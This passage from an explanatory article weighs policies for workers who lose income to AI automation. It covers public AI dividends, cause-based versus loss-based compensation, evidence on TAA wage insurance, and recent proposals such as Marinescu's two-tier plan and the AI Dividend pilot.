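| OpenAI's fund | Contributions that AI companies and the government would agree on | Citizens, with no fixed amount | A company's policy idea |
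| Byrne's fund | Stakes in return for public money, data, grid access and similar help | The British public | One MP's proposal |

### Is AI like oil?

Alaska could lease Prudhoe Bay because it owned the land. Sanders's bill instead rests on the argument that AI is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity". No government owns that knowledge, and a novelist who learned from library books owes nobody a royalty. Supporters can correctly reply that governments tax plenty of things they don't own, but voters then have to decide who should pay and how much. The argument also extends beyond one country, because people all over the world wrote the text that AI companies used. If the fund shared its $350 billion among all of them, each would get about $43 a year.

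A government can also charge an oil company more easily than an AI company because an oil well can't move. Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square, a news service, that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The government could still tax the American sales of a company that left, but taking half of its shares would be harder.

Profits may never arrive, either. Prospect warns that governments could end up with part of "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions". Even a useful AI system can earn its supplier very little if rivals offer something similar. Suppose it costs the claims firm's supplier $60,000 a year to run the system, and compare a one-eighth royalty on its revenue with half of its profit:

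| Annual licence fee | Supplier's profit or loss | One-eighth royalty | Half of the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $140,000 profit | $25,000 | $70,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 loss | $6,250 | $0 |

The system does the same work at either price, and the ten handlers have still lost their old jobs. At the lower fee, most of the value goes to the claims firm, or to the insurers if competition also forces the claims firm to cut its fees. A fund that held shares only in AI suppliers would not receive that value. OpenAI's idea of a fund that owns part of the wider economy addresses this problem better than Sanders's idea of a stake in a few companies.

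The dividend would shrink if AI companies lost value. Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear the losses rather than the government, which would have invested no money of its own. But if the shares fell by half, the same 5 percent payout would provide about $515 a person. Alaska and Norway reduce this risk by spreading their money across many industries. However, a fund concentrated in AI, like Ana's shares, may gain value just as more people lose work.

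### What an equal dividend leaves out

An equal dividend would reach people most other schemes miss. It would go to the graduate the claims firm never hired, to Beth, whose employer went bankrupt, and to a freelancer whose clients stopped calling, and none of them would have to prove that AI was to blame.

They would also get no more than anyone else. A handler who had lost $60,000 a year would receive $1,000 from Sanders's fund, and so would a colleague who had moved to a better job. The average handler in the example lost $28,500. Paying that amount to every American would cost about $9.7 trillion a year, nearly 28 times what the fund could pay out.

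If AI had displaced a million people with the same average loss, replacing all their lost income would cost $28.5 billion, about 8 percent of the payout. The government could divide the other 92 percent equally. To compensate the displaced workers, it would have to either identify the people who had lost work to AI or cover part of lost income whatever the cause, as Norway does with unemployment benefit.

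## Should payment follow the cause of a job loss or its size?

A government can charge firms according to the jobs they automate and still pay workers according to the income they lose, though many people treat these as one choice. A cause-based programme pays people who lost work to AI, as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid people who lost work to imports, while a loss-based programme pays people whose income fell for any reason. The best arguments for considering the cause are mostly about who should pay, and they don't settle who should receive the money.

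### The case for paying by cause

The claims firm saves $400,000 a year and its ten handlers lose $285,000. The firm could cover their whole loss and still be $115,000 better off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, even if they never did. Supporters of cause-based payment want the winners to actually compensate the losers.

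A firm that must cover the losses it causes also has a reason to avoid harmful automation. If the licence fee were $500,000, for example, the firm would gain $100,000 by dismissing the handlers, but it would keep them if dismissing them meant owing them $285,000 a year. At the original fee of $200,000, it would still automate because the saving exceeds the loss.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a charge of this kind, under which firms that use more AI would pay more into an insurance fund. The charge is meant to deter excessive automation, but the article notes that it might also discourage useful AI, especially at small firms. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, proposes a tax that companies could avoid by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for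 the workers they replaced.

The deterrent comes from the charge, though, and the firm pays the same amount whether the money goes to its own ten handlers or to everyone who has lost income. Paying the handlers their full loss would also weaken their incentive to take new jobs. A handler who received $60,000 while out of work, and a top-up to $60,000 in a new job, would have the same income whether or not she accepted a job at $45,000. If all ten stayed out of work, the total loss would grow from $285,000 to $600,000.

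The third argument is about consent. Congress created TAA partly to maintain support for lower trade barriers, and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu draws a parallel with AI. She argues that governments have chosen to let companies deploy AI quickly, so they should help the people it harms. In Empiricrafting's interview *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, co-host Seth Benzell asked why the spread of AI should count as a policy, and whether a government that banned AI would owe compensation to everyone who would have gained from it. Marinescu replied that the status quo may not be the right reference point. Her point was that society has decided not to control AI's effects on work very much, and that some people will be hurt.

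Her reply is a good reason to help those people, but it doesn't apply only to AI. People also lose jobs when governments raise interest rates, approve mergers or close military bases. Help based on the cause of a job loss also can win consent only if it reaches most of the people who expect to lose, and TAA didn't reach most of them. Marinescu blames a cap on its funding.

### The same loss from another cause

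Suppose a handler at another firm loses her job because the owner retires and closes the business. She earned $60,000 and now earns $45,000, the same as seven of the ten workers the AI system replaced. A cause-based programme would pay those seven but not her.

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". An older Brookings paper, *Automation and AI will disrupt the American labor force*, proposed a Universal Adjustment Benefit for all displaced workers. It would enrol them automatically in career counselling, give them more access to training, and support their incomes while they trained.

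Proving the cause of a job loss also takes time that an unemployed person may not have. Marinescu points out that a researcher could simulate an economy without AI and estimate how many more taxi drivers it would employ. An official who has to decide today whether one driver qualifies can't use that estimate.

A loss-based programme needs records of what someone earned before and after, which tax and unemployment offices mostly have. Officials must also judge why pay fell, because a handler who chooses to work half-time has a large fall in pay, as does one who couldn't find full-time work. Unemployment offices already make similar judgments when they decide whether someone quit or was laid off. This approach can't measure the loss of a graduate whom the claims firm never hired, because she has no past earnings.

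The bigger difficulty with a loss-based programme is the number of people it would cover. US employers lay off or discharge over 100 times as many workers as they say they cut because of AI. Many laid-off workers soon find jobs that pay as much as their old ones, so the programme would owe them little. But it would still spread the money raised from AI firms across far more people than a programme limited to jobs lost to AI.

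### How many payments would go to the wrong people?

Suppose 1,000 people have lost their jobs, and AI displaced 200 of them. An official applies a test that correctly identifies 80 percent of the people displaced by AI and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the rest. The programme pays 160 of the people displaced by AI and misses the other 40. It also pays 80 people who lost their jobs for other reasons, and they receive a third of the payments.

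The test looks much worse when AI causes fewer of the losses, even though its accuracy hasn't changed:

| People displaced by AI, out of 1,000 | Correctly paid | Wrongly paid | Missed | Share of payments made in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 2 | 93% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 10 | 70% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| 600 | 480 | 40 | 120 | 8% |

The first row is closest to what US employers report. They may well be undercounting, but even if the true figure were five times as high, most payments would still go to people AI had not displaced. A cause-based programme would therefore work worst at the start, when AI caused few job losses, and improve if AI came to cause most of them.

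A stricter test might accept only 2 percent of the other workers but identify only half of the 200 displaced by AI. The programme would then pay 100 people correctly and 16 wrongly, and turn away 100 who should have qualified. TAA also tended to fail by turning away eligible workers.

Whether the test is worth having depends on what the programme is for. If each award is $10,000 and each investigation costs $500, the original test costs about $18,000 for each displaced worker it pays. Giving all 1,000 people the award would cost $50,000 for each displaced worker. The test is therefore cheaper for a fund that exists only to compensate workers displaced by AI.

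For a programme meant to cushion lost income, the 80 "wrong" payments aren't mistakes, provided those people lost as much as the others. The programme fails the 760 people who get nothing, 720 of them because AI did not cause their job loss. The $500,000 spent on investigations would have paid for 50 more awards.

### What wage insurance did for people over 50

The best evidence on paying by the size of a loss comes from inside TAA. From 2009, its wage insurance for workers aged 50 or over covered half the gap between the old wage and a lower new one. If *w*₀ is the old wage and *w* is the new one, a worker's income in the new job was:

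Income with wage insurance = *w* + ½ × (*w*₀ − *w*)

A handler whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would have received $7,500 a year, bringing her income to $52,500. The payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total, so hers would have stopped after 16 months. Workers who earned more than $50,000 in the new job got nothing.

Economists expected the subsidy to get people back to work sooner. It makes any offer below a worker's old wage worth more to her, so she has more reason to search and may accept a low offer she would otherwise have refused. But she might settle for a worse job and be stuck there when the payments ended.

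In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested the policy with records on 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. They used the age limit to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, who were much alike except that only the older group clearly qualified. Comparing recipients with non-recipients could have been misleading because the two groups may have differed to begin with, as the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics explains.

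Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, and they draw some people out of work. To remove that effect, Hyman and colleagues also measured the change at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the government had refused. Those workers couldn't get wage insurance at any age, so any change had to come from something else. They subtracted that change to isolate the effect of wage insurance.

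In the first two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for the insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed. The difference faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, they earned about $18,000 more in total, excluding the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. They also spent almost four months less out of work.

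Workers eligible for wage insurance found jobs that paid about the same as those ineligible workers found, at firms of similar size and age. One likely reason is that wage offers tend to fall the longer a person has been unemployed, so returning to work sooner made up for being less choosy. Wage insurance didn't lead more people to change industries, although its early supporters had hoped it would.

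Hyman and colleagues estimate that the programme saved the government $10,818 per eligible worker over four years, before costs. Slightly over half came from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from higher income tax revenue. The subsidy averaged about $2,970 per eligible worker, because many never claimed it, and administration cost about $149, leaving a net saving of around $7,700 per eligible worker.

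This result may not hold if wage insurance is greatly expanded. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know which workers they were. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. Workers would also compete with each other for the same jobs. Marinescu notes that help with job searches stops working when everyone in a local labour market gets it, because the applicants are "trampling on each other's toes".

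The estimates also apply to people of about 50 who lost jobs to trade. Younger workers might respond differently, since they have more years to benefit from learning a new industry. Programmes in Canada and Germany had weaker or less certain results, but few people used them, and their rules were harder to meet. Canada's programme required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks.

TAA's wage insurance used both principles. A causal test determined who could apply, and the size of the loss determined the payment. Nothing in the results suggests that the test made the payments work. Hyman and colleagues found that certified and refused workers had similar characteristics, although the certified workers' firms shrank more.

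### How recent plans decide whom to pay

Wage insurance has since become common in plans for AI. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for it, along with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a federal version.

The economist Robert Litan has backed similar ideas since the 1980s. In a 2015 version, which Brookings (2016) summarised, the government would supplement the pay of laid-off workers who took lower-paid jobs, in proportion to the pay they had lost, without requiring them to show the cause of the loss. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), Litan presents a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI.

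*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines both principles in two tiers. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give people displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash from a tax on the digital sector. The insurance suits a period when people have to change jobs. The dividend suits one with too few jobs available, and the government could raise it if that shortage became permanent.

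Only the first tier needs a causal test. Marinescu suggests that an official might accept a claim if the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and her employer has recently invested in it. The ten handlers would pass easily. A handler laid off by a rival that lost its clients to the claims firm would fail, because the rival had bought no AI. A handler dismissed for poor work at a firm with a new AI system might pass. Marinescu expects errors of both kinds and says she hasn't fully worked out the process.

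Her tiers could differ greatly in cost. If all 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026 led to an average TAA wage subsidy of $5,600, the total would be about $800 million. A dividend of $100 a year for every American would cost $34 billion.

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, focuses more on who runs the insurance. Unions and other worker organisations would run unemployment funds alongside the states', and a worker who lost her job could choose between them. The fund she picked would pay her benefits and help her retrain and find work. Payroll contributions from employers and workers, along with federal subsidies, would finance the insurance. Unions in Denmark, Finland and Sweden have long been closely involved in unemployment funds, and union membership there is high.

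The proposal does not test whether AI caused a job loss. It aims to give workers more power before more jobs are automated, since only about one in ten American workers now belongs to a union. A claims handler who joined a union's fund after losing her job might have an organisation to bargain for her in the next one, but it would be too late to bargain over the system that replaced her.

AI Frontiers' proposed insurance would be mandatory for employees, freelancers and gig workers. Benefits would depend on a person's previous earnings, chances of finding work and need for retraining. Anyone who earned more than $400,000 a year within five years would repay part of their benefits. The plan is for people displaced by AI but has no procedure for identifying them.

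Two non-profit groups, What We Will and the AI Commons Project, started a pilot called the AI Dividend, which gives people $1,000 a month for a year with no conditions on how they spend it. De Boer's *Laid Off by AI* reports that the pilot is open to people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI, including call-centre workers, copywriters and journalists. Applicants describe what happened to them in a survey, and the organisers choose 25 to 50 of them.

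The pilot started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year with nothing left for administration. Paying 50 would cost $600,000. The organisers hoped to raise $3 million by late 2026, partly from AI companies, to cover up to 250 people. They plan to follow recipients through 2027. The results may show how a year of steady income helps a copywriter who has lost her clients, but they won't test whether officials can tell who lost work to AI. A survey is good enough for a charity with 25 places to fill, but a national programme that relied on one would invite people to blame AI for every lost job.

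| Plan | Who qualifies | What they get | Who pays | How it checks the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litan's 2015 wage insurance | Laid-off workers in lower-paid new jobs | Part of the lost wage | Government | It doesn't need to |
| Marinescu's AI Adjustment Insurance | Workers displaced by AI | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining and temporary wage insurance | Government | Possibly by occupation and the employer's AI spending |
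| Marinescu's Digital Dividend | Everyone | A small cash payment that can grow | Digital sector, through a tax | It doesn't need to |
| Hertel-Fernandez's union funds | Unemployed workers who choose one | Benefits, retraining and help finding work | Employers, workers and federal government | It doesn't need to |
| AI Frontiers' insurance | Employees and contractors displaced by AI | Benefits that vary with earnings and prospects | Participants, and firms according to AI use | No stated method |
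| AI Dividend pilot | 25 to 50 people affected by AI | $1,000 a month for a year | Donors | Applicants' own accounts |

### Alex Bores's AI Dividend

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has proposed a different AI Dividend. The pilot is based on each applicant's story, while his plan would start payments to the public if economy-wide indicators showed that AI was displacing workers on a large scale. An official applying his plan would not have to decide why a particular handler lost her job.

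In Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests a private version, using assets that would pay out if machines took most jobs. Employers could buy them for their staff, and cities could buy them for their residents. If the chance of a payout were 1 percent a year, insuring a $30,000 wage would cost about $300 a year. The insurance would be cheaper if the disaster were less likely, so people who disagree about AI's future could still agree to buy it.

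A trigger still has to distinguish AI from other causes. Suppose payments start when the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs falls by two percentage points while the economy is growing. The growth condition helps exclude recessions, when output usually falls too. But the United States would have met both conditions in 2010, when the economy was growing again and the employment rate for that age group was still almost five points below its 2007 level, a drop nobody blamed on AI. A false alarm that paid $1,000 to every American would cost $340 billion.

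An error in a trigger affects the whole country at once, whereas errors in individual tests are small but numerous. A trigger can also miss serious losses in a single occupation. The United States has only about 300,000 claims adjusters, for example. If all of them became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to activate any sensible trigger.

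Under Third Way's proposal, unemployed workers would qualify for benefits in the ordinary way, and those benefits would automatically expand when layoffs rose sharply. A false alarm would then cost much less, because the extra money would go only to people without work. This help also doesn't depend on a correct forecast. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner studied several possible futures for AI and the federal budget and concluded that policies that work in all of them would be especially valuable.

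### Are existing welfare tools enough?

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, argues that the existing tools of the welfare state are enough to deal with AI. Unemployment benefits already replace lost wages. If AI puts more people out of work, more will collect benefits, whether or not anyone can show that AI was responsible.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* similarly argues for repairing unemployment insurance instead of creating special aid, because unemployed workers need more help whatever happens with AI. It also points out that industrial robots reduced US employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, since most people found other work.

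Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that unemployment insurance is not ready for a broad change in the labour market. Many people don't qualify, many who do never apply, and the benefits are too low and end too soon. In most states they last 26 weeks, which is long enough to look for a similar job but perhaps not to start a different career.

Suppose a 50-year-old handler finds a job that pays $15,000 a year less and keeps it until she retires at 67, losing $255,000 in total. Twenty-six weeks of unemployment benefits would pay her about $10,000 at the average rate that Hyman and colleagues used, $5,031 a quarter. TAA's wage insurance would have paid at most another $10,000. Together they would cover less than a tenth of her loss, even before counting the wages she missed while unemployed.

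Those sums support larger and longer payments, which a legislature could provide without testing what caused each job loss. A handler whose firm closed when its owner retired may also lose $255,000. The reply therefore weakens the claim that current benefits are adequate more than it weakens Bruenig's preference for general tools.

Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that safety nets such as longer benefits have failed before and could leave millions of workers idle. Marinescu, who studied unemployment benefits during the Covid pandemic, thinks this risk matters less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people are competing for ten jobs and some apply less often, employers still fill all ten. The risk is greater when jobs are plentiful, which favours wage insurance, because it pays only people who are working.

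Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance. To keep their plan, they have to pay their former employer's share of the premium as well as their own. Edwards (2026) suggests enrolling people in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits. This too would use an existing tool, and it would matter as much to a worker whose employer went bankrupt as to one displaced by automation.

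The most serious gap is among people who have no job to lose. Equitable Growth notes that unemployment insurance typically excludes freelancers and almost all entry-level workers, for whom there is some of the clearest evidence of harm from AI. Wage insurance would not help them either. But Australia already pays unemployed people a flat, means-tested benefit regardless of past earnings. Such a benefit could reach the graduate the claims firm never hired, without anyone having to prove that there would have been a job for her.
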